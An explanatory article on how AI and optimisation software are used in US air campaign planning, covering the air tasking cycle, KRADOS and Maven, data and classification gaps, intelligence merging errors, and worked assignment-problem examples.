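# AI in the planning and debriefing of air campaigns: how it generates options and how people check them

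## How an air campaign is planned

An air campaign is a series of air operations that a commander directs toward one set of military aims over days, weeks or months. It involves strike aircraft, tankers that refuel them in flight, aircraft that watch the ground or keep enemy fighters away, and transports that bring in supplies, all sharing the same airspace. A staff has to work out which aircraft does what, when, from which base and with whose help. It has to do this again for the next day, after the weather, losses and the opponent's moves have changed the problem. Armed forces have long used computers for the clerical side of this work. They are now testing decision aids, which are software that proposes, ranks or tests options for a person who decides. Some of these aids use artificial intelligence (AI).

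An air operations center is the headquarters that plans, directs and assesses air operations in a region. The US Air Force has 21 of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for ‘Next-Gen’ Air Operations Center*, and it classes their equipment, a collection of computer programs, as a weapon system called the Falconer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff published the American procedure in *Joint Air Operations* (2019). A joint force commander runs the whole operation on land, at sea and in the air, and normally appoints an air component commander to run the flying. Under the air commander, the center has five divisions, one each for strategy, writing the plans for the coming days, supervising current flying, intelligence and reconnaissance, and airlift and refuelling.

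### Campaign, day and minute

Staffs in such a center plan on three very different time scales, and people often mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

Campaign planning deals with the operation as a whole. The staff begins with mission analysis, in which it states the problem, the limits, the facts, the assumptions and the risks. It then drafts several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission that sets out who does what, when, where and with what support. The staff tests each one in a wargame against the adversary's most likely and most dangerous actions, compares the results and recommends one to the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already allow for computer modelling in the wargame. They also warn planners against presenting air options as numbers, because a sortie (one flight by one aircraft) by a small carrier fighter is not equivalent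 to one by a heavy bomber. Software that ranks plans by numbers such as sortie counts has to account for this difference.

Daily tasking turns the campaign plan into an air tasking order, a document that assigns sorties to units for a fixed period, normally 24 hours.

Battle management starts when that day begins. When a target moves, a tanker breaks down or a patrol finds something unexpected, an officer has minutes to decide which aircraft to divert.

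Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports an experiment in which algorithms generated attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff. The headline blurs the levels of planning, and a reader could easily think the software had planned a whole war. The Air Force uses the narrower term "battle management" for its DASH-2 trial. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that the software worked through roughly 20 separate problems in an hour. The officer in charge spoke of running several "kill chains" at once, a kill chain being the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. Success at this useful task is weak evidence that the same software could build a day's plan for a whole theater, where assigning a tanker to one mission makes it unavailable to others.

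### The six stages of the tasking cycle

The air tasking cycle produces each day's order. In the first stage, objectives and guidance, the joint force commander consults the heads of the land, sea and air forces, reviews how the operation is going and updates the priorities. The most far-reaching decision at this stage is air apportionment, the priority or percentage of the total air effort that each aim will receive. The air commander recommends the apportionment and the joint force commander decides it. The air commander then issues guidance for the period in an air operations directive, which the people who choose targets work from.

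Target development comes next. Other headquarters, the land and sea forces, and national agencies nominate targets. A team in the center compares each nomination with the tasks in the directive and considers whether an attack would produce the effect the commander wants and whether anyone could measure that effect afterwards. The team then ranks the remaining targets and normally draws a cut line across the draft list where it expects the available aircraft to run out. Once the joint force commander or a delegate approves the list, planners match aircraft to the targets.

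Those planners work in the stage that doctrine calls weaponeering and allocation. Specialists estimate what each available means would do to each listed target, how likely it is to have the wanted effect, and what harm it might do to people and things nearby. Meanwhile, the air commander converts apportionment into a number of sorties by each aircraft type for each task. The other services report what they can lend and what they need, normally at least 36 hours before the day's flying starts. From this, a small team builds the master air attack plan, which matches available aircraft to tasks. The plan must leave room for refuelling, protection against air defences, reconnaissance and defending friendly airspace. Most of the cycle's combinatorial difficulty arises here, because moving one mission by an hour can upset the tanker schedule for a dozen others.

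Producing the air tasking order is more clerical, but mistakes in it matter a good deal. The production team writes it from the master air attack plan and a database of bases, units, aircraft and call signs. The order goes out with a set of special instructions and an airspace control order, which keeps aircraft and other airspace users out of each other's way. The team includes more detail when aircraft from several bases must fly a mission together than when one base flies it alone.

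In execution, units prepare and fly what the order assigns them, and the center changes the order as reports come in. The air commander may redirect aircraft that the services have handed over for joint use. Other aircraft appear in the order only so that everyone knows where they are, and the air commander needs permission from the officer who owns them or from the joint force commander to redirect them. The air commander can also delegate the power to redirect to a mission commander on the ground or in the air, as long as the center is told of every change. A program that recommends diversions therefore needs data on who owns each aircraft as well as where it is. It also needs data on what each aircraft is carrying, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that the weapons loaded for one target may not suit another.

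The cycle ends with assessment. The doctrine separates measures of performance, which track whether the force did its tasks, from measures of effectiveness, which track whether the situation changed as the commander wanted. In the manual's example, the objective is control of the air over a "Sector X". Performance is measured by the share of known enemy radars destroyed, and effectiveness by the share of friendly missions that enemy air defences still spoil. A force could destroy most of the known radars and still have almost as many missions spoiled, for instance if the radars that mattered were never on the list. Assessment draws on estimates of damage from individual attacks (battle damage assessment), and the joint force commander uses the overall judgment in the next round of guidance and apportionment.

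### Why several cycles run at once

A new order takes effect every day, but each one takes about three days to prepare, so the center is always working on several at once. The schedule below follows the pattern in *Joint Air Operations*, with weekdays in place of the manual's numbered days.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | directive | target list | order sent | flown | assessed |
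| Order B | | directive | target list | order sent | flown |
| Order C | | | directive | target list | order sent |
| Order D | | | | directive | target list |
| Order E | | | | | directive |

On Friday the staff is working on five orders. It assesses Thursday's flying while order B is in the air, order C is going out and order D already has its guidance. The first order that can take full account of Thursday's lessons from the start is order E, whose aircraft fly on Monday. Planners can and do amend the orders in between, but they are amending plans made with older information.

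The 72-hour figure allows a day to settle guidance, a day to settle targets, and a day to build and send the order. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe 72 hours as fairly standard and 72 to 96 as the normal range, and leave the exact timing to the commander's plan. *The Tasking Cycle*, a U.S. Air Force publication, gives a range of 44 to 96 hours because aircraft may fly from distant airfields, and crews and machines need time to get ready. It also notes that the stages can overlap, so the day-by-day sequence is partly a teaching device. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) call the 72-hour timeline "decades-old" and think AI gives a reason to revisit it.

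It is hard to tell how much of the 72 hours software could remove, because only some of that time goes on calculation, which a computer can shorten. Some goes on waiting for a commander to approve a list or for other headquarters to send their requests by a fixed deadline, and some goes on loading and fuelling aircraft. A faster planning tool does little to shorten these steps unless commanders also change their meeting schedule.

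### From TBMCS to KRADOS

For about two decades, the main software for the cycle was the Theater Battle Management Core System, or TBMCS. GovCIO Media & Research's *Air Force Unit Replaces Legacy IT with Kessel Run’s New Software* dates its fielding to 2000, though an officer who commanded the center at Al Udeid in Qatar said it had been in use since the 1990s. It was opaque, expensive to train people on and hard to improve. The Air Force tried to modernise the center's systems through a large conventional program, but cancelled the contract in July 2017 and the program in January 2018, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Much of the work then moved to Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit that releases small pieces and revises them with users.

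In November 2020 the staff at Al Udeid complained to Kessel Run about recurring problems with TBMCS and asked to try its successor, even if the change was painful at first. Kessel Run delivered it three weeks later, according to Katz and Ising (2021), writing for the unit. The successor was KRADOS, the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite, a set of linked cloud applications. The staff used it alongside their other tools for some months, and in early May 2021 Al Udeid became the first center to build an air tasking order with it operationally, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud*. On 20 November 2022 Kessel Run replaced TBMCS there altogether. AFCENT, the Air Force command for the Middle East, said this was the first time staff at the center had built and flown their orders without TBMCS and its separate toolkit for the master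 air attack plan.

KRADOS plans tanker missions, manages airspace, shows which friendly forces are available and assembles the order. It automates work that people had done by hand or on separate systems, but it does not generate courses of action. GovCIO Media & Research reports that certain steps in preparing the tasking and airspace orders take two or three hours with KRADOS, compared with eight under TBMCS. The figure does not cover the whole 72-hour cycle, and it describes day-to-day work at one center.

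It is still unclear whether this would hold in a large war. In DOT&E's *Air Operations Center* report for fiscal year 2022, testers judged that the new software, which the Air Force collectively calls Block 20, lacked the capabilities to support major combat scenarios. Two years later, DOT&E still had no dedicated operational test to report. Testers had watched usability sessions and a large exercise, but they had too little data to judge whether the software was effective. The centers still relied mainly on the older Falconer software, Increment 10.1.

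### Fight Tonight and the next-generation center

In December 2021 the Air Force Research Laboratory invited companies to join Fight Tonight, a $99 million program that aimed to cut the time needed to produce a master air attack plan from 36 hours or more to four. Its program manager, Lt. Col. Sean Carlson, described the existing process as cumbersome in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL’s ‘Fight Tonight’ to Prototype AI and Gaming Tech for Attack Planning*. He said a staff must commit to one course of action early to line up the logistics, and the situation has often changed by the time the plan is ready. He wanted commanders to have hundreds of options instead of two or three. In a notice quoted by Defense Daily, the laboratory also complained that planners work through the steps one after another, get little chance to analyse alternatives and spend a lot of time repairing the plan during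 execution.

Under the doctrine, work on the master air attack plan begins about 36 hours before flying, and in that time staff must also write the order and crews must prepare. A plan that itself takes 36 hours to make does not quite fit this schedule. Planners probably start earlier, from the draft target list, which the manual permits. Either way, making the plan in four hours would let a staff begin later, with more recent information, or use the time saved to compare more options.

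Jeffrey Hudack, the program's technical director, thought AI was good with known quantities, such as fuel, the matching of weapons to targets and the number of aircraft a task needs. He thought people were better with political considerations that a machine cannot readily take in. A small change to a plan currently means hours of recalculating fuel and everything that depends on it, and he expected software to do that in minutes. The second half of the design borrowed from computer games, because a commander cannot choose among hundreds of plans laid out in spreadsheets. The laboratory allowed two and a half years for building prototypes and two more for testing them and installing them in a real center. *AFRL picks up the pace of combat planning through use of AI* (Montalbano, 2025) reported that it was still testing one prototype, APEX GEAR, in September 2025. The program's four-hour figure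 is therefore a target rather than a measured result.

The Air Force also wants AI in the center's main system. On 18 February 2026 Kessel Run announced a program for a next-generation Air Operations Center Weapon System. Kessel Run's *Program Announcement* (2026) lists AI and machine learning "to accelerate decision-making", combining data from different sources, better cybersecurity and software designed for the cloud. It names connecting old systems to new ones as a risk. The current support contract, with the company SAIC, ends in summer 2027. It is unclear how the new program relates to KRADOS. The announcement mentions building on existing efforts but does not mention Block 20.

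By May 2026 the Air Force had issued a request for information and two sets of answers to companies' questions, but it had not settled how it would buy the system, according to Defense One's *Air Force wants AI in its air-ops command-and-control system* (2026). One public requirement is that the system keep working when it loses its connections, which is hard for software built for the cloud. The February schedule set a draft request for proposals for August, a final one for November and a contract for June 2027. Defense Daily's *Air Force Mulls Draft Solicitation On Future Air Operations Center Weapon System* later listed September for the draft and January for the final version. Public reporting does not make clear whether the draft came out on time or whether the June 2027 contract date has also moved.

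## The data that planning software needs

Any planning system the Air Force buys will work from the records it receives. A day's flying draws on at least ten kinds of record, and no single organisation holds them all.

| Input | What the planning tool needs | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | which individual aircraft can fly, and what each can carry | squadrons and their ground crews |
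| Crews | who is available, and qualified for what | squadrons |
| Munitions | stocks by place, type and variant | bases and depots |
| Fuel | stocks by place and type, and tankers free to deliver it | bases, depots, tanker units |
| Bases | open runways and parking, the host country's permission | base commanders, diplomats |
| Weather | forecasts for bases, routes and target areas | weather staff |
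| Airspace | corridors, altitudes, closed areas | airspace planners in the center |
| Targets | what and where each object is, and when someone last looked | intelligence staff, commands that nominate targets |
| Protected sites | everything on the no-strike list | intelligence staff, with copies at several commands |
| Enemy forces | types, positions, condition | intelligence agencies, allies |

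*Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), sets out the needs in the first four rows. The others follow from the stages of the tasking cycle. The study found the worst gaps in the records of the force's own people and equipment. Over two decades, the US armed forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly units in near real time, but they have made little progress with routine facts such as which pilots may fly which missions. A headquarters can therefore see on a live map where a squadron is but cannot tell what it could do the next day. The data in the last row are also hard to get because an opponent hides, and planning against a poorly known adversary is a separate problem.

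### The CSET study of the tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco asked what it would take to run most of the air tasking cycle, from the target list to the finished order, through one decision aid. They drew on doctrine, interviews, conversations at military commands and one author's memories of the 2003 Iraq war. They also used a 2005 Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation on choke points in an air operations center, and judged from a 2024 Air Force manual that the process had changed little since. They concluded that the main obstacle is getting access to the data, and that writing the software is easier.

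One argument about planning software compares the Air Force with parcel companies. FedEx, UPS and Amazon assign deliveries to vehicles and drivers every day, and rework the schedule when an urgent package turns up. They can do this because they keep one continuously updated record of packages, warehouses, vehicles and workers. The Air Force has no equivalent. Squadrons, ground crews and depots hold its records, which they often regard as local administration and keep in spreadsheets, slides, notebooks or memory.

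The comparison with UPS is better evidence about data than about software. The paper acknowledges that UPS does not drive through contested territory, and its authors neither built the tool they describe nor timed one in use. Still, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a similar gap in September 2026, when he said the department was "really good" at tactical uses of AI but not at understanding its entire data architecture (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He was talking about supplies for a war lasting months, a larger matter than tomorrow's pilots, but those records are also scattered among many owners.

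In the study's main example, a mission needs four weapons of a certain type. The software finds a squadron with two free aircraft, each able to carry two of the weapons, and two free pilots. The squadron appears to be a perfect match, but the weapon requires a special qualification, and only the squadron has a record of which pilots hold it, so somebody has to call and ask.

If nobody calls the squadron to fill in a blank, the result depends on how the programmers chose to treat missing entries. If the program reads a blank as "qualified", the plan looks complete and the squadron finds the fault when the order arrives. If it reads a blank as "not qualified", it drops the squadron and may send aircraft from farther away. The planner then sees a workable plan, with no sign that a better one existed. A third program might mark the blank and ask the planner about it. This is the most transparent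 design, but a staff facing several thousand such marks would soon stop reading them.

Human planners already work around missing data. Units promise the center a set number of sorties each day, by aircraft type and with a standard load. Planners match targets to those promises and contact a unit only when a target needs something unusual. The cycle continues without the missing data, but the plans are coarser. A decision aid that received only the same daily promises would produce plans faster, but they would be just as coarse.

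In recent practice, staffs have coordinated target lists mostly in spreadsheets and slides. A single master copy on a shared drive would help, but classification rules and poor connections often force commands to edit separate copies. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy will still see it listed as a target, and nothing in the file will show that the copy is out of date. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such a mistake can kill civilians or friendly troops.

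The first recommendation is to make the data available digitally by converting local reports to standard formats and turning them into continuous feeds. The second is to study how soldiers and engineers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps worked side by side to develop its targeting software, and to provide other commands with support teams that can do the same. The third is to put the tools into command centers during real operations, so that users learn to work with them and engineers hear what fails.

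Data owners may worry that outsiders will misread their records, find errors in them or ignore their limits. The study calls these worries reasonable and says owners should help decide how the software uses their records. It is also optimistic about a January 2026 order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, which requires the services to publish catalogues of their data and explain how to get access to it. That optimism may be misplaced, because the Pentagon promised common data standards in its defense review twenty years ago and issued further guidance in 2021. The third recommendation also carries a risk, since staff would discover some of the bad data while aircraft were flying missions that relied on it. The study warns that officers may check less once they believe the system has already cross-checked everything.

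### One report, from sensor to plan

Intelligence integration means combining reports from different sensors, agencies and allies into one picture, with each item dated and traceable to its source. Errors can enter at many points in this process.

Suppose a drone films a truck-mounted radar beside a road at 06:10. Collection produces the video, the time and the camera's position. During identification, an image-recognition model draws a box around the truck and labels it, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The system then estimates the truck's location as a point with a margin of error, say 300 metres. If the record leaves out the margin, the location looks more exact than it is.

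A report soon has several times attached to it, and a planner needs the time of the sighting. For example, a drone might film a truck at 06:10, an analyst might sign the report at 07:00, and a database might load it at 09:30.

The record should also include a degree of confidence. This partly depends on the model's score for its label, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high scores. The analyst's trust in the source is a separate judgment, and a single percentage on the screen may not show which of the two it expresses. Next, in the merging step, software or an analyst compares the report with existing records and decides whether the truck is new or already on the map. Finally, someone decides who may see the record, and the radar appears as a symbol on a planner's screen. If the record is traceable, the planner can work back from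 the symbol to the video.

This chain can break early because many sensors store their data in formats that other systems cannot read. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst takes inputs from different systems and enters them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalled that gathering data took 97 percent of the time and left 3 percent for analysis. His recollection is not a measurement, but it gives an idea of the burden.

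When software cannot read a report, the best outcome is an error message. If the report is dropped without one, the user sees an empty area on the map, which could equally mean that someone searched there and found nothing. A partial import can be worse, because a record that has lost its time zone or margin of error still appears as a normal symbol.

### What the Maven Smart System joins

The Pentagon's main answer to the format problem is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. Its main software contractor is the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has since added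 more.

Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and analysts check the labels. The map also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. A user can pick a detected object and compare the available aircraft or other means by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order an attack and watch the result from the same screen. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

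The best-known figure for its effect comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The smaller cell did this in a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, not in combat, so the ratio overstates what has been shown. The comparison also covers finding and assigning targets on land, which involves little of the tanker and crew planning that makes an air tasking order difficult.

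Maven still spread quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, increased demand. Every regional and functional command had licences by early 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new agreement opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps on 1 October, and that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. These figures count people with access or some activity, so they don't show how many use Maven to plan flying.

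Even Maven lacked some of the data that the CSET study covers. When the Iran campaign began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, put data scientists on its operations floor. In two weeks they built about 33 small tools, all connected to Maven, and about half are still in use. Some filled gaps in fuel and aircraft maintenance records. Another summarised diplomatic cables about which countries would allow basing and overflight. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) relies on an interview with one official and does not specify whether the tools filled the gaps with fresh reports from units or with estimates. A planner would want to know which, because an estimated fuel stock looks the same on a screen as a counted one.

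Language models draw on this joined data. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to models from outside companies, and users can question documents in plain English or build assistants for particular jobs. In an interview cited by CSIS, a former technology chief of Maven told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from the image models and look for patterns over time. They can also help an analyst interpret an adversary's intentions and sketch possible courses of action. A single source, who had seen Palantir demonstrate Maven, told the BBC that officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors (republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). A wrong label from an image model can appear in such a brief as fact, and one page leaves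 little room for dates and margins of error.

For most of this time the language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". He also said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The BBC's sources, however, said that the department was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. On 5 October an official said the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael's comments about preference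 and speed don't show whether the new models summarise intelligence more accurately than Claude did.

### Classified records and allied networks

A report that every system can read may still be classified too highly for the person who needs it. MeriTalk's *GAO Pushes DoD to Create Framework for CJADC2 Investments* reported that GAO auditors found overly restrictive classification to be "a significant hindrance" to sharing command data, and that military officials told them they knew of no organisation working on a solution. Software on a network with a lower classification normally plans as if the withheld record did not exist. Its user usually cannot tell that anything is missing, because marking the gap would reveal part of the secret.

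At the start of Epic Fury, Air Force Special Operations Command built a tool to move threat warnings from Top Secret to Secret faster. The command's drones and other aircraft were flying near Iranian threats that national agencies had information about, but that information was Top Secret and the cockpits could receive only Secret. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads the command, told a Senate committee on 12 May 2026 that people had taken 20 to 30 minutes to move a warning from one level to the other. With AI "bots", nine crew members could do it in two to three seconds, according to *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026). People were "on the loop", which usually means that they supervise the process and can step in but do not approve each item.

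That makes the step 400 to 900 times faster. The figure covers only the last step, in which the tool converts a finished piece of intelligence and delivers it to the crew. If a satellite detects a threat and analysts need 40 minutes to recognise it and write it up, the crew now learns of it after about 40 minutes instead of 60 to 70. That can matter a great deal to an aircraft already near the threat. But the figure does not measure whether the intelligence was right, or account for conversion mistakes that could remove a detail the crew needed or leave in one that exposes a source.

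Conley also said the command had data indicating that the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft", but he did not present it. By then Iranian fire had brought down two crewed US aircraft and reportedly destroyed about 24 Reaper drones. Losses might have been higher without the warnings, so these figures do not refute his claim. Testing it would require counting how often crews changed course because of a warning, and in how many of those cases the threat was real.

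Sharing data with allies is harder still. The US shares classified information with partners over separate networks rather than one integrated network, according to the DoD Inspector General (2025), so an ally's command system cannot simply open and use an American record. Defense One (2025) also reported that many countries that had joined earlier Space Flag exercises, which train for fighting in space, could not take part that year because the US could not release the plan behind the exercise to foreign officials.

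In a shared air campaign, each ally's software plans with incomplete information. A liaison officer may know that something is missing, but neither staff can see which aircraft or threats the other has left out. Maven has a disclosure feature that tracks requests, sends approved products to partner networks and uses a language model to search the release rules. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that AI tools also apply those rules to produce a version of each day's order for every partner. This would save a lot of clerical work, but someone would still have to check what the software removed, because a missing airspace restriction is a danger to the ally's pilots.

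### Undated records and double counts

Old information does the most damage when it looks new. If a record has no date, software may treat it as current or fill in the date it entered the database. Filling in that date is worse, because a five-year-old report loaded yesterday then appears one day old. The user can spot an empty date field if the screen shows one, but must check the original to detect a false date. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to what appears to have been faulty historical data.

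Software needs the date and time of a sighting to estimate how far to trust the position. Suppose a certain kind of vehicle moves on average once every 12 hours, at random times. The chance that it has not moved *t* hours after the sighting is *e* to the power of −*t*/12, which is about 61 percent after 6 hours and 14 percent after 24. A building's coordinates can remain correct for decades while its use changes completely.

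Double counting can arise when the software merges reports from different sources. Suppose a drone films a radar truck, and an intercepted signal places a radar 400 metres away. If each position has a typical error of 300 metres, the combined error is the square root of 300² + 300², or about 424 metres, so the two reports could easily describe one radar. They could also describe two. If the software wrongly keeps both, the plan assigns aircraft, escorts and fuel to a radar that does not exist, and after an attack the map still shows one radar left. If it wrongly merges them, a real radar disappears from the plan. A wrong merge is harder for users to catch because the map no longer shows two nearby symbols that they might question.

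A repeated report can also create false confidence. Suppose a radar is as likely to be present as absent, and a certain kind of report is four times as likely if the radar is there as if it is not. One such report raises the odds that the radar is present to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A second, independent report raises them to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. But if the second report is an ally's summary of the drone video behind the first, the probability should stay at 80 percent. Software can detect the repetition only if both records name their original source, which agencies often remove before they share a report.

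## Assigning aircraft to tasks by optimisation

Matching aircraft to tasks, which mathematicians call the assignment problem, is the oldest and most dependable part of automated planning. Harold Kuhn published an efficient method for solving it in 1955, long before machine learning was practical. Some of the software that armed forces now present as AI does much the same job as his method.

### The basic problem

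Each task has a value, and each pairing of a flight with a task has an estimated chance of success. Multiplying the two gives the pairing's expected value. A program called a solver then searches for the set of pairings with the largest total expected value that follows the stated rules. In the simplest version, the rules are that each flight does at most one task and each task gets at most one flight.

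The value of a task is *v*, the chance that a given flight succeeds at it is *p*, and *x* is 1 if the plan assigns that flight to the task and 0 if it does not. The solver chooses the values of *x* that maximise the sum of *v* × *p* × *x* over all pairings of flights and tasks.

Suppose three reconnaissance flights can photograph three sites, and each photograph is worth 1. The staff estimates these chances of success:

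| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Flight B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Flight C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A planner might take the highest number first, which means assigning A to task 1. The best remaining number is then C on task 2, which leaves B with task 3. The total is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.9, so this plan should produce 1.9 photographs on average. The best plan assigns A to task 2, B to task 1 and C to task 3, for a total of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.1. The numbers for A and C each fall by 0.1, but B's rises by 0.4.

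The total is an average, so the result on a particular day can be higher or lower. If the flights succeed or fail independently, the chance of getting all three photographs under the best plan is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32 percent. A commander who can use the photographs only as a complete set should have the solver maximise that chance instead. Here the same plan is best on both measures, but in other cases the best plan can depend on which measure is used.

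If each task gets one flight, three flights can be assigned to three tasks in only six ways, which a person can check by hand. With twenty of each, there are about 2.4 quintillion possible plans. Kuhn's method finds the best one without listing them all, and in its modern versions, doubling the number of flights and tasks takes only about eight times as much computation.

### Constraints that link the pairings

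That speed depends on each pairing having a fixed worth, whatever the rest of the plan looks like. In real flying it rarely does.

Time windows are the simplest case in which a table with one number per pairing of aircraft and task no longer describes the problem, because whether an aircraft can do a task depends on where it was before. *Algorithms for Optimizing Fleet Scheduling of Air Ambulances* (2020) sets out a model in which an aircraft cannot leave one mission for the next before the first mission's time limit, and must reach the second before that mission's limit.

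Fuel adds a second kind of dependence. In a small test problem from *Optimal Mixed Discrete-Continuous Planning for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2021), drones must photograph several regions and land, and a tanker can refuel them in flight. A full tank lasts a drone 50 seconds, and to refuel it must slow down and fly close to the tanker. The solver must choose the order of the regions and the meetings with the tanker together, because the order that would be best without refuelling may take a drone far from the tanker just as it runs low on fuel.

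To match many tankers with many receivers, researchers have borrowed from factory scheduling. Kaplan and Rabadi treated tankers as machines and the aircraft waiting for fuel as jobs. According to *Methods for Stochastic Collection and Replenishment (SCAR) optimisation for persistent autonomy* (2016), they assumed the receivers were already flying in formation behind the tanker, so their model left out travel time. *The Dynamic Bowser Routing Problem* (2017) points out that this kind of model ignores the geography of the theater. The fuller military version of the problem includes geography and ranks several goals, so the shortest tanker routes are not necessarily the best. Problems of this kind are generally NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

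Crew rest ties one day's order to the next. If a crew must have a minimum number of hours between landing and its next take-off, a late flight on Tuesday makes that crew unavailable on Wednesday morning. Maintenance ties schedules together over a longer period. Each aircraft has a limited number of flying hours left before an inspection, and *Mixed-integer optimization for multi-year military aircraft fleet management* (2026) lists preventing inspection bottlenecks as one aim of a good schedule. A program that optimises each day alone can cause such a bottleneck by using the same well-equipped aircraft until they are all due for inspection together.

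Routes that are safe individually can be dangerous when flown together in shared airspace. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Mallard, a program for civil air traffic control that simulates all the flight plans in a sector at once and accepts them only if every aircraft stays safely separated under a range of uncertain conditions.

Planners may also want to send two flights to one task. If flight A has a 0.8 chance of succeeding at task 2 and flight B has a 0.5 chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, assuming independence. Adding the two chances would give 1.3. B adds only 0.1 if A also goes, compared with 0.5 if B goes alone. Military researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, which is also NP-hard.

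Finally, a planner may have several goals rather than a single total to maximise. *Extending QGroundControl for Automated Mission Planning of UAVs* (2024) lists eight quantities that a drone planner might care about, including finishing time, risk and fuel. Because a plan that finishes sooner may burn more fuel, a solver can return a long list of plans, none of which is better than another on every measure. A related system, in *A revision on Multi-Criteria Decision Making methods for Multi-UAV Mission Planning Support* (2024), ranks the plans but shows all of them to the operator, who makes the final choice.

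### Exact solvers and heuristics

An exact solver finishes with a proof that no better plan exists. The usual method is branch and bound, which the three flights can illustrate. The solver splits the problem into cases and calculates an upper limit on the value of any plan in each case. Suppose it has already found the plan worth 2.1. If A does task 1, the most that B and C could add is 0.5 and 0.6, even if the solver lets both of them do task 2. The limit is 2.0, so it can discard every plan that sends A to task 1. If A does task 3, the limit is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.9, so it can discard those plans too. The only two plans left send A to task 2 and are worth 2.1 and 1.8, which proves that no plan is worth more than 2.1.

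Even if the solver runs out of time, the limits show how far its plan could be from the best. For example, if it has found a plan worth 1.9 and no plan can be worth more than 2.2, its plan is at most 0.3 short of the best.

A heuristic is faster but does not prove that its plan is the best. One heuristic takes the highest number first. Another starts from any plan and swaps the tasks of two flights whenever the swap raises the total. It cannot improve the 1.9 plan, because swapping A with B or B with C gives 1.9 again, and swapping A with C gives 1.8. The best plan requires all three flights to change tasks. Simulated annealing, which Kaplan and Rabadi used for refuelling, can still find it because it sometimes accepts a swap that brings no gain or even a loss. If it swaps A with B for no gain and then A with C, it reaches 2.1.

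For a long time nobody could tell how good the heuristics for weapon-target assignment were, because there was no exact answer to compare them with. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* provided limits on how good an assignment could be. Its methods solved cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly and came close to the optimum for 200 of each, within a few seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, extended branch and bound. A branch-price-and-cut solver starts with a small set of candidate assignments, adds others only when they could improve the result, and uses extra constraints to tighten the limits. The basic weapon-target problem leaves out the tankers, crews and air corridors of a master air attack plan.

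### Replanning after a change

Suppose flight B breaks down before take-off. If the staff leaves A and C where they are, the plan is worth 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. Solving the problem again moves A to task 1 and C to task 2, which raises the value to 1.5, but both crews must then prepare for a new task. Two compromises, each worth 1.4, change only one crew's task.

If the score doesn't account for the disruption a change causes, the solver will always choose the plan that scores 1.5. To prevent this, planners can subtract a penalty for each crew whose task changes. Each change in this example gains 0.1, so any penalty above 0.1 keeps the crews on their original tasks. Planners set the penalty by judging how much confusion a late change causes, and it should probably rise as take-off approaches.

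Another option is to repair only the part of the plan that no longer works. Mallard does this with a method called plan splicing. It stores each flight plan as a chain of actions, inserts a correction such as a sideways shift into the segment where two aircraft conflict, and leaves the earlier and later actions in place. Local repair is fast and easy for people to follow, but it can miss a better plan that needs changes elsewhere, as the pairwise swaps did. In an air campaign, one repair may also force another, for instance when a delayed flight misses its tanker.

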